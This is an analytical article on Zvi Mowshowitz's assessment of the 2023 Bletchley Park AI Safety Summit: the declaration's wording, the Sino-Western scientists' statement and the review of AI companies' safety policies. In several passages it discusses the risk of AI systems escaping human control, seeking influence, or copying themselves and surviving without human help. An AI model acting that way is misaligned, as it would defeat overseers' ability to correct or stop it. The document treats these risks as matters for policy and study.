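# Zvi Mowshowitz's "On the UK Summit": an assessment of the 2023 Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit

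## The Bletchley Park summit and Mowshowitz's verdict on it

The AI Safety Summit, which the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, was the first international summit on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. It brought together governments, companies and researchers. On 7 November, the American writer Zvi Mowshowitz published a long assessment, "On the UK Summit", on his newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase, and on the discussion site LessWrong. He judged the summit a modest success. He mainly regretted that the governments had avoided naming the danger he worries about most, which is that AI could kill everyone or permanently end humanity's control over its future.

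### Who met, and why

Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) reports that Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, agreed with President Joe Biden in June 2023 that Britain would host a summit on the risks and regulation of AI. Sunak explained in a speech on 26 October that AI was developing at unprecedented speed and that countries that wanted its benefits would have to deal with its risks. The summit focused on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. It was held at Bletchley Park, the Buckinghamshire estate that housed Britain's codebreakers during the Second World War and has a place in the early history of computing.

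About 150 people attended the summit, according to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). On the first day, they held roundtables on the kinds of risk that frontier AI creates and who should deal with them. On the second day, leaders and their deputies met AI developers and civil society groups and agreed on a plan for testing new models. The summit produced the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement by 28 countries and the European Union, along with a commission for a scientific report led by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and a promise of further summits in South Korea and France.

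Much of the interest before the summit was in who would attend. LBC's *Who is and is not coming to the AI Safety Summit?* (2023) reported on the opening morning that Biden and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, were staying away. The US and France still took part, and Biden sent Vice President Kamala Harris. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brad Smith of Microsoft attended. China also took part, and its vice minister Wu spoke about AI safety at the same event as the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) list of confirmed attendees included the Chinese Academy of Sciences among its research bodies. Mowshowitz headed his passage on China's participation "Someone Picked Up the Phone".

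On 30 October, two days before the summit opened, Biden signed an executive order on AI that ran to more than a hundred pages, and the G7 group of rich democracies released a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. Merve Hickok, who heads an AI policy nonprofit, told VentureBeat that her colleagues called the week "the World Cup of AI policy," which the article used as its title. An executive order cannot make new law, but it can direct federal agencies, which the Bletchley Park declaration could not do. Mowshowitz thought the order had "somewhat overshadowed" the summit and called the timing unfortunate. He also covered the order first. By the time of *AI #36*, his weekly roundup for 2 November, he had published a close reading of the order and a separate collection of reactions to it, and he left the summit until the following week.

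The British government had set its own measure of success well in advance. It published five objectives on 4 September, and Matt Clifford, who with Jonathan Black was the prime minister's representative for the summit, shared them on 10 September, the date that Mowshowitz gives. In substance they were:

1. a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of the need to act on them;
2. a process for continued international collaboration on frontier AI safety, including support for national and international frameworks;
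3. measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer;
4. areas for joint research on safety, such as evaluating what models can do and developing new standards;
5. a showcase of how safe development would let people use AI for good around the world.

None of these objectives requires a rule, a limit or a deadline. Governments can achieve most of them just by talking at a meeting, so one that sets such goals is likely to meet them. Mowshowitz noticed this, and wrote that the official summary of the summit looked like an exercise in "declaring objectives technically achieved" in order to declare victory. He almost certainly meant the chair's summary, which goes through the five objectives in turn.

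### Catastrophic and existential risk

In 2026 the podcast team behind The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison* put Mowshowitz's output at five or more long posts a week and called him "the closest thing the field has to a running chronicle". "On the UK Summit" consists of quotations and his replies, as does *Reactions to the Executive Order*, from the week of the summit, which he introduced as a compilation of other people's responses together with "my reactions to those reactions". He quotes the Bletchley Declaration paragraph by paragraph with a few lines of comment under each, then does the same with social media threads by officials, researchers and people who attended. He did not attend the summit himself. His opinions are scattered among long quotations, and the often celebratory tone of those quotations is not his.

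Most of his complaints depend on the distinction between catastrophic and existential risks. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, such as mass deaths, that need not threaten humanity as a whole. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. A terrorist who used an AI model's help to make a biological weapon and killed a million people would have caused a catastrophe. It would be an existential disaster if AI systems permanently escaped human control, even if many people survived.

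Catastrophic and existential risks call for different policies. After a catastrophe, survivors can investigate, pass laws and do better next time, which is how most safety regulation has come about. After an existential disaster, nobody can correct the mistake, so a government that waits for clear evidence of harm may act too late. The two risks also require different safeguards. For example, filters that stop a model from explaining how to culture a pathogen don't stop a model from working against its own developers.

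Politicians at the summit could have followed scientists in using the word "existential". Mowshowitz reproduces a joint statement by Western and Chinese scientists, among them Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, that distinguishes near-term misuse by terrorists from a serious later risk that future systems "may escape human control altogether". The signatories concluded that AI may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades. The governments' own declaration went only as far as "catastrophic" harm. Mowshowitz wrote, "We've gotten up to catastrophic risks. We still need to fully get to existential."

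Mowshowitz faulted the official summary for mentioning neither existential nor catastrophic risk, which was somewhat too harsh. Those words are hard to find in it, but part of the idea is there. The UK Government wrote that participants considered loss of control one of the particularly pressing harms, along with misuse and sudden leaps in capability. In describing the work of its new AI Safety Institute, it also placed loss of control among "the most extreme risks of all". Permanent loss of control is half of the definition of existential risk, but the officials did not say that the loss might be permanent or that people might die from it.

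### The verdict

Mowshowitz opens by complaining that there was a lot of talk for the amount of action, and a lot of diplomatic agreement for the amount of substance in that talk. Days of meetings ended in "rather unspicy summaries and resolutions". Participants softened their language on the issues that matter most, enough that he thought the actual mission was in danger. Sunak, who had spoken plainly about extinction before, was more guarded this time. Mowshowitz still calls the summit "a net highly positive event versus not having it".

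Mowshowitz thought the Bletchley Park summit was very good compared with having no summit, but in some ways disappointing compared with what it might have been. He took up the harder standard of what it would take to make AI safe only in *AI #37*, his roundup for 9 November. The columnist Matthew Syed had argued in *The Times* that the politicians at the summit were out of their depth, that incremental measures would make little difference and that only a full moratorium on AI development offered any hope. Mowshowitz replied that Syed "may well be right" and that a moratorium could easily turn out to be the only workable option. He still favoured trying other things first, because results so far had been better than he expected in many areas. He also saw a risk that people who take small steps will fool themselves into thinking they have acted.

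The governments had promised two more summits, in South Korea and France, and Mowshowitz writes, "given that, I am willing to declare this a success". In that passage he does not base this judgment on the declaration, China's signature or the new arrangements for testing models.

The promise to meet again could prove valuable if later summits take up the hard questions that Bletchley Park left unanswered. The UK Government recorded eight matters that participants discussed and left for later sessions. Several people suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. Others raised the idea that governments might presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe, or might test models early in training as well as just before release. Kanjun Qiu, the founder of an AI company, made a similar point about the value of further summits in a thread that Mowshowitz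 quotes in full and calls insightful throughout. Qiu wrote that many attendees had not expected the further summits, and that a fixed series of them gives governments a standing reason to talk to each other about AI.

Mowshowitz counts the two follow-up summits as equals, which makes the promise look a little larger than it was. The technology minister Paul Scully (2023) told Parliament on 9 November that South Korea had agreed to co-host a "mini virtual summit" within six months. Everyone would not meet in person again until the French summit, a year away.

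Mowshowitz's "one area of strong substance" was the British government's push to get the leading AI companies to publish their safety policies. Seven of them did so on 27 October, five days before the summit began. So in his view, the best thing about the summit came more from the deadline it created than from anything said there. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI who had helped run a workshop on what the summit should try to achieve, described the summit as "a forcing function" for the release of these policies. The published policies support Mowshowitz's comparison with a world without a summit better than the two future meetings do, because those meetings were still only promises.

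Mowshowitz was less impressed by the summit than Heim, whose review he was answering. The workshop had come up with six aims, and three months later Heim thought the summit had done well on nearly all of them: a consensus statement from governments, the beginnings of new institutions, commitments from companies, greater awareness of the risks and a series of future summits. Heim was waiting to see whether it would achieve the sixth, spreading British policy ideas. Mowshowitz found the lack of actual British policy noteworthy. He called cooperation between Britain and the United States "the lowest of low-hanging fruit" and thought the test of any international institution would be China. He welcomed China's presence but thought any concrete joint policy was still a long way off. He agreed that awareness had gone up but also called this a red flag, because people often talk of raising awareness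 when they are not doing anything. He added that national security officials, whose support any serious policy would need, still seemed to take only misuse by foreign adversaries seriously as a threat.

Ian Hogarth, who led the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, went further than Heim and announced four wins out of four. Mowshowitz thought this was the correct thing for someone in that job to say and said he would have done the same. He wrote, "These are modest wins, but they are wins indeed."

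Other observers judged the summit by different standards, some more favorably than Mowshowitz and some less. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* (2023), an Oxford commentary from the week after the summit, said that leading on AI safety was obviously in Britain's interests and that the event was something of a coup for Sunak. That is a fair judgment of British influence but has little to do with AI. GZERO Media's *Did the US steal the UK's AI thunder?* reported that experts admired Sunak for getting China to sign, but treated the agreement as an unenforceable statement of intent, which is close to Mowshowitz's view of the talk and the action. A letter from trade unions and others, including the AI researcher Gary Marcus, was more critical, calling the summit a lost opportunity "dominated by big tech". When Musk shared his low opinion of the summit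 with a sigh, Mowshowitz answered, "One step at a time."

Mowshowitz, the critics and the officials mostly agree about what happened, but disagree about whether a first step deserves credit before anyone has seen the second. Mowshowitz is more generous than the critics and less sure of himself than the officials. He admits in his closing remarks that diplomacy is hard for a civilian to interpret, especially from a distance, and asks, "What is cheap talk? What is real progress?" Cheap talk is a statement that requires no sacrifice from the speaker and that the speaker would make whether or not any action was coming. Earlier in the post, he had the same problem with a progress report from Hogarth's taskforce. He wrote that it was good diplomatic talk, but since it would have been the right thing to say "in all worlds", he learned little from it about which world he was in.

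The same doubt applies to the promise on which Mowshowitz based his verdict. Hosting a summit takes more work than signing a declaration (Hogarth reckoned that organising one was at least a hundred times the work of a wedding), so agreeing to host one is somewhat better evidence of intent, but only of the intent to meet. Mowshowitz wrote that in five years, in November 2028, people might look back on the summit as a watershed, or they might say that "nothing important happened that day", and neither would surprise him, "nor would something in between".

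## His reading of the Bletchley Declaration

The governments at Bletchley Park published their declaration on 1 November, the first day of the summit. Mowshowitz introduces it drily, saying that no summit is complete without a declaration, which "gives everyone a sense of accomplishment" and establishes what they have agreed on, if anything. He then reprints the text and comments on it passage by passage, more kindly than he introduced it.

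### The text and his comments

The UK government published the official text as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In the first three paragraphs, the signatories praise what AI could do for health, education, science and the climate. They note that people already use it in housing, employment and justice, and list matters that need attention, such as human rights, fairness, bias, privacy and deceptive content. Mowshowitz calls this "fine and highly unobjectionable" and asks whether there is any actual content.

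The Declaration's substance begins in its fourth paragraph, where the signatories turn to frontier AI. They write that substantial risks may come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". (Alignment means that an AI system tries to do what people want it to do.) They worry especially about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and they see potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". Mowshowitz thought the paragraph was far from perfect but about as good as anyone could reasonably have expected. "Catastrophic" was not as good as "existential" or "extinction", he wrote, "but will have to do".

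He was more enthusiastic about the fifth paragraph, which he read as setting up two regimes. For ordinary AI, each country may classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws. For risks specific to frontier AI, the governments "resolve to intensify and sustain our cooperation". He called this very good progress and said that six months earlier he would have been thrilled to hear that things would get this far.

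Mowshowitz's reading is too generous. He took the governments to be promising cooperation to contain frontier risks, but they resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on them. In their agenda for frontier AI, they write of building "respective risk-based policies across our countries" and accept that their approaches may differ with national circumstances. So they kept their national discretion over frontier AI too, and promised to keep talking about it.

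The sixth paragraph is about helping developing countries build AI capacity. Mowshowitz could not tell what action might follow from it, but he liked the aim because he expected that even modest efforts to spread AI's everyday benefits would improve lives and reduce inequality. The signatories then assign "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety to the developers of unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems, and they "encourage" everyone concerned to be open about their plans to measure, monitor and mitigate harmful capabilities. Mowshowitz thought this was too weak given the danger, but "at least directionally correct generic talk".

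Under the declaration's agenda, the governments will build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and each will develop policies based on those risks, with more transparency from companies, better testing tools and more public-sector expertise. Mowshowitz paraphrased the agenda as "Risks exist, so we will develop policies to deal with those risks." He had hoped for better but was happy with it for now.

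Nothing in the declaration binds anyone to do anything. The governments affirm, welcome, recognise, encourage and resolve, but they set no limit on any model and give no regulator a new power. They use "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times. The only date they commit to is in the last line, where they look forward to meeting again in 2024.

Mowshowitz thought the signatories included everyone who had released an important model or played a large role in AI. Besides the United States, Britain and the European Union, they include Japan, South Korea, India, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Kenya, Nigeria and, "most importantly", China. New Zealand joined in October 2024. He named Russia and perhaps North Korea as missing. He would want both in any framework that could fully check dangerous development, and he thought China's full support would make it far easier to bring them in.

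### Whether the governments neglected existential risk

Mowshowitz wrote in his opening summary that the declaration "neglected existential risk". This is correct as a description of the wording, since neither "existential" nor "extinction" appears in it. The closest phrase is "issues of control", and the governments did not say what those issues might lead to. Readers who already worry about AI escaping human control will recognise the subject, but others could think the phrase refers to a software fault.

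An earlier draft was plainer. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, quoted a version dated 16 October, in which the problem of control was that AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". The negotiators cut that clause. They also removed the word "dangerous", changing "most dangerous capabilities" to "most significant capabilities" and "potentially dangerous" to "potentially harmful", but they kept "catastrophic". The draft supports Mowshowitz's complaint about softened language. But the passages that Milligan and Deutsch quoted don't mention extinction either, so the British may never have asked for that word.

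The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) named only two categories of risk as the summit's focus, misuse and loss of control. Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister, chaired a first-day roundtable devoted to loss of control. According to the roundtable chairs' summaries, which Britain published the same day, the group concluded that current models do not present an existential risk and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build systems that would substantially evade human control. It also found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future models. It thought that more restrictions on some aspects of frontier development, "or potentially even a pause", might be suitable in the near term.

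Mowshowitz does not discuss this session. He wrote that people at the summit had agreed that risk exists, but "not the risks that count". That is accurate about what governments were willing to sign but unfair to the roundtable, where participants discussed exactly the risk he cares about, even if they agreed only that nobody could dismiss it. The two documents differ because Britain, as chair, could publish a summary on its own authority, while a declaration could go only as far as its most reluctant signatory would allow. That constraint is probably the best argument for his view that the declaration was about as good as anyone could get.

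### Sunak's closing remarks

Mowshowitz was less forgiving of Sunak, whose speeches, unlike the Declaration, did not need the approval of 27 other countries. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, on 26 October, Sunak (2023) had quoted the experts' statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". In his closing speech a week later, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he spoke only of "the most extreme risks of even losing control of AI completely". Mowshowitz guessed that Sunak was trying to maintain the consensus, but still found it "deeply disappointing".

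Sunak had also said on 26 October that this was not a risk people needed to be losing sleep over right now. When he took questions at the end of the summit, a reporter asked him when they should start. Sunak answered that people should not lose sleep, because experts disagree about these risks, but that governments should act despite the uncertainty. Mowshowitz thought the first half of the answer made no sense, because disagreement among experts about whether a disaster is coming is hardly a reason not to worry. He agreed with the second half, and pointed out that acting under uncertainty is "the metaphorical lose sleep response". Sunak was in effect telling governments to worry and the public not to. Mowshowitz still thought Sunak handled most of the questions well and was clearly paying attention.

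Sunak had retreated a little less than Mowshowitz suggests. McElroy (2023), in *Rishi Sunak warns on Terminator AI threat to nuclear systems*, quotes him as saying on the same day that there was a case that AI may pose a risk "on a scale like pandemics and nuclear war". Those are the two comparisons in the experts' statement about extinction, though Sunak left out the word "extinction".

### The Chinese and Western scientists

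The day before the summit, Chinese and Western scientists released a joint statement that named existential risk. Mowshowitz called the statement "the real thing". *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), published by CHAI, Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley, gives the full text in English and Chinese. The statement came from a meeting at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, which Russell and Yoshua Bengio convened with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, and Zhang is a former president of the technology company Baidu.

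The scientists also asked for measures that a government could write into law:

- mandatory registration of models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies;
- independent third-party audits of frontier developers' information security and the safety of their models;
- red lines that, if a system crosses them, require its immediate shutdown, including every copy, with developers showing regulators during training and before release that their systems will not cross them;
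- at least a third of AI developers' research and development spending on safety, with governments funding academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion.

The governments asked companies to be open about their plans, whereas the scientists wanted auditors. The governments also proposed no equivalent of the scientists' red lines or spending target.

Mowshowitz cautioned that such a statement is only as strong as its signatories. Yao and Zhang are highly respected and, he had heard, help shape China's AI strategy, "but I do not know how much that is worth". The list gives some reason for caution, because only four of the 19 signatories worked at Chinese institutions. But one of the four, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, chaired a roundtable at the summit the next day, so these were not outsiders. A year later, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) found growing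 evidence that the Chinese Communist Party's leaders were aware of potentially catastrophic AI risks and were considering how to tackle them. That makes the Chinese signatures look more significant than they did in 2023, although it does not show that the scientists changed any leader's mind.

After using GPT-4 to compare the English and Chinese versions, Mowshowitz also worried, unnecessarily, that the Chinese one mentioned existential risk more briefly. The Chinese sentence is complete and slightly firmer, using *jiang*, roughly "will", where the English says AI "may pose" an existential risk. The Chinese version also has developers obtain regulators' approval, while the English asks them to satisfy regulators.

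### Objections from other directions

Control AI, a campaign group founded in October 2023, shared Mowshowitz's complaint but was less patient. It objected that the governments had failed to name extinction in the declaration and that Sunak had failed to mention it at the close. The group gave a more positive assessment in a later account of its work, *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*. There it takes credit for a speech in which Sunak recognised the extinction risk, and for keeping the governments from endorsing the companies' "scaling policies", which it regards as permission to build ever more powerful models. The governments did not endorse these policies, but it is hard to know who deserves credit for the omission.

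Gary Marcus and the trade unions signed an open letter that made nearly the opposite complaint. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, reports that more than 100 organisations and individuals told Sunak that the event was "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks. They wanted attention for people whom algorithms fire or unfairly profile for loans, and said the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected.

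Mowshowitz mentions the letter in one sentence and does not answer it, which is a pity, because its point about the companies does not depend on anyone's view of extinction. If the firms that build the systems help write the rules, the rules may be too lenient, and someone who shares Mowshowitz's fears has at least as much reason to object to that. The letter's point about speculation is weaker as a criticism of the declaration, which came out two days later and mentions employment, housing and bias. The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks* reports that Jack Stilgoe, a University College London professor who has criticised the focus on existential risk, was "pleasantly surprised" by how many risks the governments covered. But in *AI Summit's Bletchley Declaration does little to address tech harms*, Amnesty International worried that the governments were paying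 lip service to human rights, since they did not refer to their existing obligations under international law.

Mowshowitz does reply elsewhere in the post to the idea that one set of risks distracts from the other. Kanjun Qiu had reported that an early keynote speaker called this a "false debate", and that many solutions, such as making infrastructure harder to attack, help with both. Mowshowitz emphatically agrees and calls the supposed tradeoff "itself a distraction from doing good things".

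After the Paris summit of February 2025, the Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green wrote *The Paris AI Summit*, in which they welcomed a shift away from the "AI safety" rhetoric about existential threats that they associated particularly with Bletchley Park. They preferred the attention that governments in Paris gave to human rights, sustainability and the future of work. Mowshowitz, by contrast, thought Bletchley had neglected existential risk. He is right about the signed text, but the academics' description fits Sunak's speech of 26 October and the British agenda much better than the declaration.

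One LessWrong commenter objected to the venue, calling it regressive to build a new coalition when the United Nations already includes every country. The commenter proposed a Security Council resolution treating increasingly powerful AI as a threat to all nations, and saw this as the most direct route to a ban. This would bring in Russia and North Korea, whose absence Mowshowitz noted. But Russia, China and the United States can each veto a resolution, and a ban would require far more of them than Bletchley did. The commenter also conceded that the International Atomic Energy Agency, the obvious model for inspections, had not been very successful since at least the early 1990s.

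### Agreement on direction

Matt Clifford said after the first day that key people on all sides agreed more than their quarrels on Twitter suggested. Mowshowitz replied that "such declarations are designed to paper over differences", and that everyone could sign this one and keep arguing. But he added that being able to paper over them still reflects a lot of agreement, especially about direction.

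Some evidence supports the second half of that. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in The Week's *When Rishi met Elon*, called it a major achievement to have China and the United States co-sign a statement on frontier AI risks, given how fraught the politics were. An Australian commenter recalled that Ed Husic, the minister who represented Australia at the summit, had dismissed concerns about catastrophic AI risk in a newspaper article that June. Five months later, his government signed a declaration that used the word "catastrophic". Australia gave up very little by signing, but a government that still found the idea ridiculous would have had a reason to resist the wording.

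Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, welcomed the consensus but thought the test would be cooperation on concrete governance. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023), he hoped the next summit, in South Korea, would produce agreement on international standards and monitoring.

### The wording in Seoul and Paris

In Seoul in May 2024, the governments used a milder adjective for the danger but described it more specifically. The Star's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024) quotes them on "severe risks", including models that could "evade human oversight". That description is closer to the October 2023 draft than to the final Bletchley text. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, they also agreed to work together on thresholds for such risks, which goes further than promising to understand them.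 Twenty-seven countries and the European Union backed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Mexico and New Zealand had joined since Bletchley, but China was missing, as were Brazil and Ireland.

The emphasis changed in Paris. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* lists priorities including jobs, sustainability and avoiding market concentration, but none that mention catastrophe or loss of control. "Safe" is the fifth of seven adjectives for what AI should be, after "open", "inclusive", "transparent" and "ethical". China signed this time, but The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports that the United States and Britain did not.

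Bletchley is the only one of the three summits where China and the United States signed the same text about the dangers of frontier AI. Mowshowitz had accepted the word "catastrophic" as a step towards "existential", but by the Paris summit the governments were moving away from such strong language.

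## His assessment of the companies' safety policies

In September 2023, Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, asked the leading AI companies to publish their safety policies. The policies were the companies' own accounts of how they kept their AI safe, and were voluntary commitments that no law enforces. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* (2023) lists the six companies that answered on 27 October: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Inflection AI was a late addition.

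On the same day, the government published its own list of 42 good practices in nine areas. These included testing models for dangerous capabilities, researching risks, labelling AI-generated material and securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model and remove its safeguards. Officials described the list as a point of reference and said it was not government policy.

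The government asked the companies about nine broad areas, and the detailed list of 42 practices came out on the same day as their answers. This may explain some of the gaps that reviewers soon found. Mowshowitz mistakenly wrote that the government had asked the companies how they would implement the 42 practices.

### The 15 reviewers and their scores

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues (2023), a group of 15 researchers in AI safety, governance and forecasting, checked the policies against the list within days. They gave a company two points for each practice it met, one if it might have met it and none if it failed. At least two people checked every score. The maximum was 84 points, and the percentages they published imply these totals:

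| Company | Score | Points out of 84 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 69 | Controls on training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 63 | Scaling policy still in preparation |
| Microsoft | 75% | 63 | Relied on OpenAI's unfinished scaling policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | 62 | Scaling policy still unpublished |
| Amazon | 58% | 49 | Little on risk reporting or outside audits |
| Meta | 48% | 40 | Securing weights and preventing misuse |

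One point is worth about 1.2 percentage points, so OpenAI finished one point behind Google DeepMind and Microsoft. If the reviewers had judged one "maybe" differently, the three would have tied or changed order.

The equal weighting of the 42 practices is a bigger problem. Responsible capability scaling requires a company to say in advance which dangerous capabilities would make it slow down or pause. Only Anthropic had published such a policy. Yet the average area has fewer than five practices, so a company that met none of the practices in an area of that size would lose only about nine points, or 11%. Microsoft referred readers to the scaling policy that OpenAI was still writing, and scored one point more than OpenAI. All six companies met the practice of conducting research to advance AI safety, perhaps, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues thought, because the government had worded it too broadly.

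In *On the UK Summit*, Mowshowitz described a table of scores as what you get from "grading on a curve one answer at a time". He added, "Reality does not grade on a curve." A dangerous model is no safer because its developer was more careful than Meta. His criticism of the reviewers is half right. They measured every company against a fixed list that all six could have failed, which is not grading on a curve. But they did grade one answer at a time, and a company can do well on 41 practices and still cause a disaster by neglecting one other.

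In his follow-up post that December, Mowshowitz wrote that the UK had done the grading, which is almost certainly a mistake. The government published no scores with the policies. His complaint that the table underrated OpenAI fits the 15 researchers' scores, and later in the same post he guessed that "the CFI reviewers" had looked at individual points. CFI is the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, which published the review. The mistake could lead a reader to think that the British government had officially given Meta a failing grade.

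### His own ranking

Mowshowitz put Anthropic first and OpenAI clearly second, "by a substantial margin", and otherwise accepted the reviewers' order. In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had ranked Anthropic first with OpenAI close behind, then Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. His MIRI colleague Matthew Gray, who had read the policies more closely, thought Anthropic and OpenAI were about equal. Mowshowitz had read and cited both reviewers, so their agreement does not independently confirm his ranking.

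Soares would have given every company an F, though "some get a much higher F grade than others". He thought any progress towards AI smarter than humans carried an unacceptable risk, so no policy for doing it carefully could pass. He wanted governments to appoint independent actuaries to assess each company's risks, because how companies behave matters, not what they write. Gray agreed that the documents alone gave little to judge by. One company offered up to $15,000 for reports of security flaws and another up to $20,000, and he doubted that this mattered.

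Mowshowitz rated OpenAI much higher than the reviewers did because he considered its past conduct, while they judged only what the companies had written. He gave OpenAI particular credit for spending more than six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before release.

### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic had published its responsible scaling policy (RSP) in September 2023. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had helped to develop the idea of RSPs. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines an RSP as a statement of what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue. Mowshowitz wanted the definition to refer to what a developer *claims* it can handle.

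Anthropic's version sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Its models at the time were at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it could give real help to someone trying to cause a catastrophe, for example with a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. If a model reached a level, Anthropic was committed to having that level's safeguards in place before it trained or released anything more capable.

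To find out when a model was getting close to danger, Anthropic would test what the model could do each time its "effective compute" (the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method) grew fourfold. Anthropic meant its warning thresholds to go off while a model was still about a sixfold increase away from real danger. Since effective compute would grow only fourfold between tests, a model just under the threshold at one test should still be short of the danger at the next.

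This reasoning works only if capabilities grow smoothly and tests reveal everything a model can do. Mowshowitz wrote, "I do not trust these kinds of assumptions."

Anthropic's policy was to pause training and study the risk if a model crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready. It could then decide that the test had been too cautious, write a new one and resume training. Mowshowitz called this a "takesies-backsies" clause and worried that a company under pressure would find it too tempting. He also saw the opposite danger, that people will avoid triggering a pause they cannot reverse. He was firmer about a released model that proved more capable than its tests had shown. Anthropic planned to stop taking new customers while it assessed the risk, but he would have shut the model down before assessing it.

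Mowshowitz still praised much of Anthropic's policy. He considered its promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause one of its most important commitments. He also liked its serious approach to protecting model weights. Anthropic did not count a model's trained refusals when deciding the model's safety level, because someone who stole the weights could remove the refusals for less than 1% of the cost of training. He thought all this showed that people at the company were truly worried.

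His main objection was that the most important parts of Anthropic's policy were "IOUs". The company had not defined ASL-4, the level at which a model might survive indefinitely in the real world or greatly speed up AI research, but promised to do so by the time it reached ASL-3. He also wanted numbers in place of words such as "unlikely", which one reader might take to mean one in ten and another one in a thousand. He explained that he was evaluating the policy "as if I do not trust you" because other companies might copy it and people under great pressure would have to apply it.

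Mowshowitz also could not find a clear condition that would make Anthropic stop training. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, at length on this point. Habryka argued that Anthropic would pause if its security was not good enough for the next level, but that it was confident it could put that security in place, so no discovery about a model's abilities would by itself halt training. Mowshowitz agreed, though he thought the rules on releasing models did constrain the company. He proposed calling the document a responsible *deployment* policy instead.

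Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, was more favourable. He put the probability that Anthropic's ASL-3 tests would give warning before an irreversible catastrophe at well over 90%. He had advised Anthropic on some of those tests, so he was not neutral. But he too wanted more clarity about ASL-4 and independent oversight of changes to the policy.

### The other companies

OpenAI had announced a "Risk-Informed Development Policy" but had not finished it. Mowshowitz liked the principles and the emphasis on catastrophe, which he found even stronger than Anthropic's. But he complained that OpenAI had committed to nothing, since it gave no numbers and did not say which findings would lead to which actions.

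Mowshowitz thought Google DeepMind was focused on the wrong danger because its answers were "entirely" about misuse. That slightly overstates it, since Gray quoted a passage in which DeepMind listed misaligned behaviour by the AI itself alongside help with building a bioweapon. Gray also found that DeepMind changed the subject when the government asked about monitoring misuse. It described using the records of AlphaFold, its protein-structure system, to count the benefits to researchers. Mowshowitz did like DeepMind's plan to predict a model's capabilities before training and check during training that the model was not exceeding the prediction.

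Mowshowitz covered the remaining companies briefly. He said that Microsoft was leaving safety policy to OpenAI, Amazon had written corporate generalities, and Inflection had said nothing of substance. He was harshest on Meta, which publishes the weights of its models for anyone to download. Meta would not promise to withhold the weights of a model that proved dangerous enough, a promise he called "the most basic step of all". A company cannot take back weights it has released, so it can't fix a danger it discovers later. This was also where the reviewers deducted the most points from Meta, although they acknowledged that the debate over open models was emotive.

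### A prototype or a substitute for regulation

Critics of RSPs feared that governments would take companies' promises as a reason not to act. Akash, a LessWrong commenter whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued that a small improvement can do harm if it uses up a limited period of political attention. Simeon Campos, in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, thought RSPs would be harmful by default and wanted companies to adopt established risk management methods instead. METR itself expected that voluntary commitments would not be enough.

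Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered this fear in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*. He compared AI to a car industry in which any new model might suddenly have a dangerous power, such as a rocket boost. Companies therefore needed to test often and decide in advance how they would respond. He presented RSPs as a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it, and said governments could turn the best parts into rules with proper oversight.

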